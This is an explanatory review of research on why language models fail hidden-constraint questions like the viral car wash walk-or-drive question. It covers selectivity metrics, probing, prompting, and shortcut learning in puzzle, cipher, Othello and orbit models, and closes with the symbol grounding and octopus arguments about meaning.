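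A model that always answers "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1. It answers every original question correctly, but its selectivity (S) is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. Claude Opus 4.6 also has a p_A of 1.00, but its p_R is 0.18, so S = 0.82. GPT-5.4 has a p_A of 0.92 and a p_R of 0.31, so S = 0.61. The two models differ by eight points on the original questions and by 21 points in selectivity.

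These figures come from 100 pairs of nearly identical everyday questions. One pair differs only in whether the object is a "couch", which is too heavy to carry, or a "lamp", which is not. Five people judged each question, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the better option for both questions. They then asked each of ten models every question seven times.

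| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity S | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the constrained answer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters. The human figure is inflated, because the same ratings were used to remove questions that people disagreed about. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead of less than a point is therefore little evidence of a real difference, and the other models may be closer to people than the table suggests.

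Accuracy on the original questions is higher than balanced accuracy by

p_A − (1 + S)/2 = ½[p_R − (1 − p_A)],

which is half the difference between how often a model applies a constraint that isn't there and how often it misses one that is. For GPT-5.4 this comes to about 11 points. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so a test made up only of questions like the car wash flatters every one of them. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the original questions and fourth on selectivity. In 19 of the 100 pairs, it usually picked the constrained answer both times.

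Selectivity counts the two kinds of mistake equally, though they usually aren't equally serious. Driving to a car wash to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while walking there to get the car washed wastes the whole trip. A cautious default may therefore be a reasonable policy for an assistant, but it isn't evidence that the assistant has worked out what the situation requires.

### How distance and the constraint combine

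Why do so many models say "walk"? Li and colleagues took seven openly available models and calculated how strongly each one leaned towards either answer:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A positive score favours walking, a negative score favours driving, and a score of 0 means even odds. The distance varied from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for two destinations: the car wash, where driving is right at any distance, and a coffee shop, where the right answer depends on the distance.

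In all seven models, the score for the car wash fell with distance along nearly the same curve as the score for the coffee shop, but was lower by a roughly constant amount. (The correlation between the two curves was 0.80 to 0.97.) If the need to bring the car decided the answer, the curve for the car wash would be flat and stay below zero at every distance. Instead, that need counts as one consideration in favour of driving, and a short distance can outweigh it.

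| Model | Score for coffee shop at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Average shift due to the constraint | Shortest tested distance at which it favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the only one of the seven that got the car wash question right. But the constraint shifts its score slightly less than it shifts Qwen3-32B's, and much less than Qwen3-4B's. GPT-OSS-120B gets the question right because it has only a weak preference for walking to begin with. Even for coffee ten metres away, it favours walking by odds of only about 2.5 to 1, so a modest shift is enough to make it favour driving. Qwen3-32B favours walking so strongly at short distances that it would still recommend walking to a car wash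 a kilometre away.

A model that is right for this reason should fail on similar questions, and GPT-OSS-120B does. When asked about a flat tyre and a tyre shop 80 metres away, it favoured driving in only four of six phrasings. It was right 32% of the time on a wider set of questions where an object has to be at the destination.

The sweep measures the model's preference for the next word before it has written out any reasoning, so it doesn't show how a reasoning model reaches its answer. The setup also matters. In Opper's test, which also asked for a reason, GPT-OSS-120B chose to drive only once in ten tries. A constant shift isn't a fault in itself, because a large enough shift gives the right answer at every distance. In a similar sweep that varied how far somebody had to carry a heavy purchase home, four of six models chose correctly at every distance.

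### Which constraints models miss

Before they built the validated pairs, Li and colleagues put a broader set of questions to 14 models. It covers five kinds of hidden constraint:

| Constraint | What the obvious answer overlooks | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | An object must be at the destination | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | A step or opening time | The store is closed | 81.7% |
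| Scope | The place doesn't offer the service | A gas station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | The method can't do the job | A person can't carry a sofa home | 91.0% |
| Validity | Something needed isn't in working order | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Presence constraints were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. They were also the hardest in the validated pairs. When a presence constraint applied, the ten models chose the answer it required 73% of the time, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for the other kinds. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

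This doesn't fit the grounding explanation neatly. The weight of a sofa is at least as physical as the location of a car, and people learn it by lifting things. If models failed because they lack physical experience, they should also struggle with capability questions, but they get 91% of them right.

Presence questions may be hard because they often mention a short distance, which was the most misleading kind of cue in the test. Accuracy was 74% on questions with this cue and 83% to 91% on questions with other cues, such as a low price. On 19 scenarios written in three versions, accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as the misleading cue became weaker. All three versions require the same knowledge, so missing knowledge can't explain the difference.

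### Asking for the missing fact directly

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, call this pattern salience bias, in which prominent details draw a model into a calculation while it overlooks what the task requires. Their test, SaliTrap, released in July 2026, has 1,145 requests that nobody can carry out as stated. In one, a shopper wants to pay for 280 yuan of supermarket goods with amusement-park tokens, mentions a discount, and asks how much change to expect. In another, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take. A model passes only if it points out the problem and doesn't supply the plan or calculation.

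The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of the traps, and eight avoided fewer than 30%. These rates don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote requests whose traps a model avoided too easily and kept the ones that caused failures. The four models they used for this were also among the 12 tested.

The scoring is also strict, because a model fails if it recognises the trap but still does what the user asked. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 13.5% of cases. GLM-5.1 did it in 44%, more often than it avoided the trap (27%), so most of GLM-5.1's failures came after it had identified the problem.

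Wu and colleagues then took cases of this kind from four models and asked the models about the relevant fact without the story or the numbers. The models judged the impossible claim correctly in 90% to 97% of cases. The researchers conclude that the models have the common-sense knowledge and that the task's framing suppresses it.

The conclusion is probably right for these cases, but the experiment adds less support than it seems to. It covered only responses in which the model had already recognised the trap, so the knowledge was never in much doubt. It left out responses with no objection, where the knowledge might be missing. Every claim in the follow-up was also impossible, with no feasible twin for comparison, so a model that answered "not feasible" to everything would have scored 100%, just as a model that always says "drive" passes the car wash test.

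Jo's follow-up question has a similar weakness, because it points straight at the mistake. Whenever Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed, Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" After the bare question, the model then corrected itself 95% of the time.

Wrong answers that contain the relevant fact are better evidence that the knowledge is present, because the model produced the fact without a hint. In Opper's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense only "if you need to drive the car into the car wash anyway", and then chose to walk. About a tenth of the failures in Jo's experiment were like this. One response recommended walking and added that the user could drive the car through the wash bay on arrival.

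Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for the knowledge inside two open models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that used the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt to predict whether the constraint applied. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. Yet the strength of its signal was only weakly correlated with the answer the model favoured (0.13 and 0.22).

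They take this to mean that the models represent the constraint but hardly use it. However, the two versions of a question also differ in wording, so the probe may instead tell them apart by the kind of errand they describe. In that case, the answer would have no reason to depend on what the probe detects.

In a second experiment, the researchers copied part of a model's internal state from a run where the prompt stated the constraint and pasted it into a run where the prompt left it unstated. In Qwen3-14B this multiplied the odds of the right answer by nearly 600 on average, but it had little effect on questions from which the constraint had been removed. In GPT-OSS-20B it did almost nothing. Qwen3-14B can evidently use the constraint once it is made explicit, but this doesn't show that the same information was present when the prompt left the constraint unstated.

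These results make it unlikely that models fail such questions because they don't know that a car wash needs a car. The evidence is strongest for simple facts that appear throughout the training text, and it barely covers facts that people seldom write down. Supporters of the grounding explanation could also reply that storing a fact is different from picturing the situation. A person who imagines walking to the car wash may immediately see that the car is still in the driveway.

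### Prompts that tell the model to check

If models have the knowledge but don't use it, a reminder to check might be enough. Jo's four steps worked this way for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wu and colleagues also report large gains from telling models to check first whether the tools and conditions meet the physical requirements of the task. With this instruction, GLM-5.1 avoided 57% of the traps, up from 26%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided 43%, up from 13%. But neither study included questions without a hidden problem, so some of the gain may come from models becoming more suspicious in general, which would lead them to raise unnecessary objections to ordinary questions.

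Li and colleagues tested three prompts on both versions of each question, asking four models to think step by step, to list the conditions for achieving the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by four points, the only statistically significant improvement among the 12 combinations of model and prompt. The same prompt probably made GPT-OSS-120B worse. Listing the conditions barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy on the original questions, but made it apply constraints that weren't there five points more often.

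These results are consistent with Jo's, because the models had little room to improve. Three of the four already gave the constrained answer at least 92% of the time when that answer was correct, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0% on the car wash question. A prompt can help a model that always misses a constraint but do nothing for one that usually errs by applying constraints that aren't there.

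Grading can also make a problem appear where there is none. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers and gave it a description of the hidden constraint, as researchers often do. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the twin questions as wrong because it enforced the constraint where it no longer applied. Without the description, it made no errors. Li, Krishnan and Padman found that similar prompts made models apply absent constraints far more often, but this result is hard to rely on because a single language model graded the answers. On the validated pairs, where a program read off the chosen option, asking for step-by-step thinking changed the rate by about one point at most.

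A prompt that works alone may also stop working in a real product. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, gave the car wash question to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short prompt containing the four steps, the model was right in all 100 runs. Jo then put the same steps inside an interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, and the model was right in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

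Jo attributes the drop to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to give its conclusion before it has reasoned. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then worked through the four steps and correctly identified the constraint. That response fits this explanation well, but the long prompt differed in many other ways, including casting the model as a job candidate in an interview. An experiment that changed only the order of reasoning and conclusion would show whether that order caused the drop.

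### Is the question unfair?

When the car wash question spread, some people blamed its wording. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one user who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The question doesn't specify where the car is, so it might already be at the car wash. The question is also odd because offering two options usually implies that both would work, and hardly anyone who wanted a clean car would consider leaving it at home, so a listener might reasonably look for another reading.

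The complaint has some merit. Only 71.5% of the 10,000 people Opper asked the same question chose to drive. Li and colleagues considered a car wash scenario for their 100 validated pairs but excluded it because it failed their checks even after a rewrite. The checks covered whether people agreed on the answer, how confident they were and how natural the wording was.

But ambiguity about where the car is doesn't explain most of the failures. When Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the car was in the driveway and the user at home, it still recommended walking in 14 of 20 runs. The models also justify walking by the short distance and the fuel, and don't suggest that the car is already at the destination. They miss other presence constraints too, in the validated pairs where at least four of five people agreed on the answer.

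A model could ask the user what they mean, but Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, thinks this "would get annoying really quickly". Asking also shouldn't be necessary here, because a short answer such as "drive, unless the car is already there" could cover both readings.

### Newer models and the fame of the question

A question that goes viral soon stops being a good test. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM researcher, says that people can no longer reproduce the failure because the question is on Reddit and models have learned it. That can't explain the early successes, because Opper published its results four days after the original post, too soon for any of the 53 models to have been trained on it. For later models, a right answer to the exact question is weak evidence, and related questions are more informative.

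*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) includes questions that leave an obvious practical requirement unstated. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Another asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired. Eight models averaged 40% on these questions, and the older GPT-4o got none right. There were only five such questions, though, and Tang didn't measure how people do on them. The boat question is also disputable, since a boat that needs repair may not be fit to sail.

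The validated pairs are better evidence. In July 2026, five months after the question became famous, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly every time a presence constraint applied, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 did so 96% of the time. These four models can do more than repeat the answer to one famous question. GPT-5.4 was right only 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, so whatever they had learned about the car wash didn't carry over to similar cases.

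Hay suggests that most of the models that fail are small or have their "thinking" mode switched off. Opper's results only partly fit this. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, chose to drive in two of ten runs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model, did so every time. Since Opper didn't use twin questions, nobody can tell from its test whether the small model took the car into account or simply favoured driving.

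There don't appear to be any published results on the car wash question or similar questions for the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable and Gemini 4. The closest evidence is Claude Fable's near-human score on SimpleBench, but the prompt for that test includes a hint that ordinary users don't give.

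## What do models learn in place of general rules?

A model that knows a car wash needs a car, but still recommends walking there, has learned something that works for most errands rather than a general rule that works for all of them. Outsiders can't easily tell which of the two a frontier model has learned, because they don't know what its training data contained. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from small models that researchers train themselves, on games and simulated worlds whose rules they know completely.

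### A model that fails the easiest puzzles

In the 15 puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model only on solutions to this puzzle. Each solution was a string of tokens: the starting position of every tile, the number of the tile moved at each step, and a full stop once the tiles were in order. A conventional program produced a million solutions, each from a random starting board.

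The trained model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new boards. It can't have memorised them, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. But when Bhatia gave the model a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already in order, where it only had to produce the full stop. The model assigned probabilities above 97% to its first wrong moves.

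The training boards explain the failure. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million starting boards in the training set probably include none. But all million solutions pass through a board one move from the end. The model makes the right move there after a long series of moves, but fails when the same position is the starting board. A rule such as "if one slide finishes the puzzle, make it" would work in both cases because it depends only on where the tiles are, whereas what the model learned also depends on how they got there.

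### Likely answers and common tasks

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer". To decode a message, you shift each letter back by 13. This method works equally well for a sensible sentence and a jumble of words.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on messages in this cipher. Some decoded to likely sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and others to unlikely ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones.

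The size of the shift mattered too. Internet users often hide spoilers with a shift of 13 but rarely use 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 was also better at calculating (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than (7/5)x + 31, which has no common use.

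McCoy and colleagues had predicted these effects from the way language models learn. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given the coded message is proportional to a product:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right measures how well the answer fits the coded letters, and the second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text. A program that shifts letters exactly gives every wrong answer a fit of zero, so the second factor can't affect the result. A model that shifts letters imprecisely gives some wrong answers a positive fit. Suppose the right answer fits ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times more likely as text. The product of the two factors is then ten times higher for the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues expect a system trained to predict text to behave as if it did this calculation,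 whether or not it actually does.

They used simple prompts and argued only that unlikely answers and rare tasks are harder for models, not that models are incapable of these tasks. The next year they repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report that o1-preview's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Both figures are much better than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no smaller.

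The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. The model correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters, though it used far more tokens for second letters. It sorted words into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into alphabetical order, but did clearly worse at reverse order when the researchers made the task harder by using only words that begin with "i". An easy test can hide a difference in performance between common and rare tasks, because a model that gets everything right makes no errors to compare.

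### Arithmetic from many partial rules

At school, people learn to work out 226 − 68 in columns, borrowing a ten to turn 6 − 8 into 16 − 8 and then moving left. The procedure works for numbers of any length. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four openly available language models to see whether they do anything similar.

The researchers first found the parts of each network that matter for arithmetic. They gave the model "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one part with activity recorded during a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer changed, that part mattered. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for nearly all of the model's arithmetic.

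None of these neurons works out the answer, 158. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to simpler facts, such as the first number being even. Each neuron has a small effect, but many of them together make the right answer the most likely one.

Such rules can combine to pick out one number. Suppose the first neuron narrows the answer to the range from 150 to 180. A second favours answers ending in 8, because the two numbers end in 6 and 8. That leaves 158, 168 and 178. A third favours the range from 155 to 165, so the model reaches 158 without borrowing. Nikankin and colleagues call such a set of rules a "bag of heuristics".

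The researchers tested the idea by switching neurons off. Without the neurons for one partial rule, accuracy on the sums it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. The model still got some of the covered sums right because other partial rules favoured the correct answer. When the researchers switched off neurons for several rules that apply to the same sum, the model usually got that sum wrong.

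On average, slightly more neurons were relevant to the sums Llama3-8B got wrong than to the sums it got right, but their combined push toward the right answer was weaker. The errors therefore don't come from sums that the rules fail to cover. A user couldn't spot these sums in advance, because they look no harder than similar ones.

Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of partial rule themselves, and 9% of the important neurons did not fit any of them. The models they studied also treat each number up to some limit (1,000 in Llama3-8B) as a single token, so the input is not split into the digits that the school method needs. A model that splits numbers into digits might work differently, and so might a reasoning model, which can write down each step.

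Writing the steps down should help most with long multiplication. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* explains that the task requires storing partial products until they are added, and that standard training doesn't teach models to do this.

### The Othello board

The best-known evidence that models learn more than surface patterns, despite what the sliding puzzle and the sums might suggest, comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs all over the board, which a list of past moves doesn't state.

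Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model on lists of moves from 20 million Othello games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The moves were random but legal. In new games, the model's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained a model without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. It made illegal choices 0.02% of the time, so it can't have been recalling games.

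They also trained a probe to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the network was untrained. As with the car wash probe, this alone doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test this, the researchers changed the internal activity until the probe read one disc as the other colour. The model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

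Later work strengthened the result. The first probe had to be fairly complex, which raised the suspicion that it was computing part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the model. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a much simpler probe works if it classifies pieces as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recovered the board layout from seven different language models with up to 99% accuracy.

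The model had formed a world model, an internal representation of a situation and how it changes, from strings of tokens alone. This counts against the claim that predicting the next token can never produce one. It doesn't show whether the representation is complete, or whether the model can use it for anything other than predicting moves.

### Directions without a street map

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a complete world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

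Their main experiment used the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. They computed a route for each ride and wrote it as a list of compass directions, one per intersection. They trained one model on shortest routes and another on random ones. Both gave valid directions for 99% of new trips, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

The researchers then drew the street map that the second model's directions implied. It contained streets that the model labelled as running northwest but ran east, and streets that would need bridges to cross others. Scattered mistakes don't explain these flaws, because when the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

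To see whether this mattered in practice, they forced the model to take detours. At each intersection, there was some chance that they would replace the model's choice with a random legal direction, and the model had to continue from there.

| Chance of a detour at each intersection | Valid trips, model trained on shortest routes | Valid trips, model trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
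| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The 1% chance of a detour applied at every intersection. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 directions, and the chance of completing 38 without a detour is 0.99³⁸, or 68%. The model completed 69% of its trips. The comparison is rough because routes vary in length, but it suggests that almost any detour made the model fail.

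The model trained on random routes coped well, although its implied map was the one with the impossible streets. An incoherent map therefore doesn't always cause failure on detours, and the coverage of the training routes seems to matter more. Random routes go everywhere, including down streets that lead away from the destination, which shortest routes never take. The random-route model was also larger than the first, but size doesn't explain the difference. A third model, the same size as the random-route one but trained on slightly varied shortest routes, did as badly as the first.

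The same pattern appears in Othello. Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on random games kept playing legally after forced moves, while a model trained on championship games failed immediately. Good players avoid most possible positions, so their games contain little evidence about what the rules allow in those positions.

### What a model of orbits learned about gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to much else. The force between two bodies is

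F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that can predict orbits, as Kepler could, has also learned something like Newton's law.

Researchers trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. To find out what it had learned, they developed a test called the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. The test is easiest to follow in a simpler world they also studied, in which a walker moves along a line of five positions by going left, going right or staying put.

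1. Choose the world model to test for, and list its states. Here the states are the five positions.
2. Create a small dataset in which the answer depends only on the state. Give each position a label of 0 or 1 at random, and label 100 sequences of moves by where they end.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on this dataset, which means training it a little further, and record its predictions for new sequences.
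4. Repeat with 100 datasets, each with its own random labels, and compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

From position 1, the sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. A model that keeps track of positions should give the two sequences the same label in every repetition, whatever the label happens to be. It should also tell different positions apart. Two quantities measure this:

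R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A model that always predicts 1 gets a perfect score on the first measure but fails the second. The researchers rescaled both so that 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 means perfect. On the five-position line, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.48 on the first measure and 0.68 on the second, even though the next move it rated most likely was always legal.

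For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The orbit model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. When the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, its predictions were poor. They used a program to find the formula that best fitted those predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. The program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that received the true states led to the correct law in all five samples.

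Vafa and colleagues suggest that models keep only what the training task requires. When they fine-tuned an Othello model to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The model's only task had been to predict legal moves, so it didn't need details of the board that don't affect them.

Their own data also show that such a model learns a great deal, and that what it learns can be very useful for new tasks even though its world model is incomplete. After further training to judge which colour has more discs, the Othello transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that had never seen a game.

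The orbit result may also depend on how the researchers set up the model. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so the model had to learn from scratch which tokens stood for neighbouring places. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers can learn the Newtonian model if their design builds in a few general assumptions: that nearby positions are similar, that small errors shouldn't throw off later predictions, and that the next position depends on the recent past. The length of the history available to the model determines which kind of world model it learns. Learning by prediction can therefore lead a model to the law behind the orbits, though the original model, which lacked such assumptions, predicted accurately without learning that law.

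### Do small models tell us anything about large ones?

Nothing in its training required Bhatia's model to learn about nearly solved boards, because it saw only sliding tiles. Its failures may not carry over to frontier models, which are larger and learn from text about almost everything. The taxi and Othello results support this objection, because models trained on more varied routes and games were far more robust. Frontier models can also produce new mathematical proofs, which they can't do by looking up familiar cases.

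Some of the same signs appear in larger models. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about seating three people, and it solved every puzzle that had a single solution. They then tested whether it treated equivalent descriptions alike. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" describes the same seating as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so any further statement that fits one fits the other. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this kind of consistency.

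The 2025 orbit study included a small test of three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, together with ten values of an unnamed "outcome", and had to fill in the rest. The outcome was the force of gravity, and multiplying it by the squared distance from the sun gives the same number every time. That number is about 0.0212 for the first two values in the published example, and dividing it by the squared distance gives each missing value. The models' predictions were mostly poor.

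Newton's law appears throughout the training text, so these models probably learned it but didn't apply it, as in the car wash example. But the test covered only five solar systems and required hundreds of numbers in a single answer.

Two studies from 2026 include newer models. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) compares the probabilities that models assign with those of a mathematically ideal reasoner. Across nine OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6, the newer ones were no closer to the ideal than the older ones. OpenAI provides these probabilities for its recent models only when their reasoning is switched off, so the study did not test what they can do when they write out their steps.

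Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that typing errors in a tenth of the words lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it. They attribute such losses to mistyped words splitting into rare tokens. Some of the loss may be unavoidable, because corrupted numbers caused most of the failures on arithmetic problems, and a reader often can't tell what a mistyped digit should have been.

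Other evidence suggests that frontier models now follow some explicit rules well. GPT-5.4, for example, lost little accuracy on Golikov and colleagues' scrambled competition problems, some of which resemble ciphers. Today's best models can probably decode a shift of 12, at least if they write out the letters. The small models are best taken as proof that a model can perform almost perfectly with an incomplete rule. They can't show how often this happens in frontier models.

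### Why the failures are sudden

A shortcut and a general rule give the same answers on familiar cases. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training data, so once a shortcut gets nearly all of those cases right, few errors remain to push the model towards the rule. Testing the model on cases from the same source won't show which one it learned either. If Bhatia's model failed on every board within 20 moves of the solution and solved all the others, it would still score 99.99997% on random boards.

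When a case is unfamiliar, the shortcut still produces an answer, often with high confidence. The resulting errors on easy problems surprise people because they judge difficulty by the number of steps, and a person who can solve an 80-move puzzle can also solve a one-move puzzle. For Bhatia's model, difficulty depended on how common the starting board was in training, and the one-move puzzle's board was among the rarest.

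Walk-or-drive questions and altered riddles probably work in a similar way. On most errands a short distance is a good reason to walk, and a riddle that looks familiar usually has the familiar answer.

This explanation is circular if "unfamiliar" just means any case the model gets wrong. McCoy and colleagues avoided this by measuring in advance how likely each sentence was, and Bhatia avoided it by counting how many boards lie close to the solution. Nobody outside the companies that build frontier models can do the same for most questions people ask them, so for those questions the explanation remains plausible but hard to test.

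A lack of grounding can't be the only cause of brittleness. Ciphers, sums and sliding tiles require no experience of the physical world, and the training data for the puzzle and the board game contained everything needed to work out the rules. The models still learned something narrower than those rules.

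## Can a system trained on text know what its words refer to?

The complaint that language models lack grounding started as a claim about meaning, years before people tested the models with questions about car washes. The claim was that a system that has only handled words can't know what they refer to, however well it uses them. Two thought experiments made this claim famous, one about a dictionary and one about an octopus.

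### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner looks up a word and finds a string of unfamiliar characters, and looking those up only leads to more, without end. Harnad thought this would be difficult for an adult who already speaks another language but might be possible, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts using their own language and their knowledge of the world. He thought it was impossible for someone learning a first language, and a computer program is in that position.

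The argument has five steps:

1. A symbol system combines tokens by rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes.
2. The shapes are arbitrary. Nothing about the word "horse" resembles a horse.
3. Defining one token only leads to other tokens.
4. So if the output means anything, the meaning comes from the people who read it, as it does with a book.
5. For the symbols to have meaning of their own, some of them must connect to things by a route other than symbols, and that route is the senses.

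Most of the dispute is about the end of step 5. Many philosophers agree that words need some connection to things but deny that the connection has to be made through the system's own senses.

It is also unclear whether step 2 applies to language models. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. The vector for "horse" ends up near the vector for "mule", so it isn't arbitrary in the way the word's spelling is. Harnad didn't count neural networks as symbol systems. He hoped they would connect the word "horse" to actual horses by learning to recognise the animals from sensory input. But a network trained only on text receives no such input, and its vector for "horse" is still only near the vectors of other words.

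Harnad thought a word could be grounded through its definition, without its own link to the senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a definition that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognise a zebra when they see one. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) explains that the endless search from definition to definition stops once enough of the defining words are grounded, and examines how large that starting vocabulary must be. Harnad's argument implies that a model trained only on text has no grounded words to start from.

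### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Thirty years later, *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applied the argument to language models. In its thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts replying in that islander's place.

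The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander describes a newly invented coconut catapult, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply followed similar messages in the past. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation,

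M ⊆ E × I,

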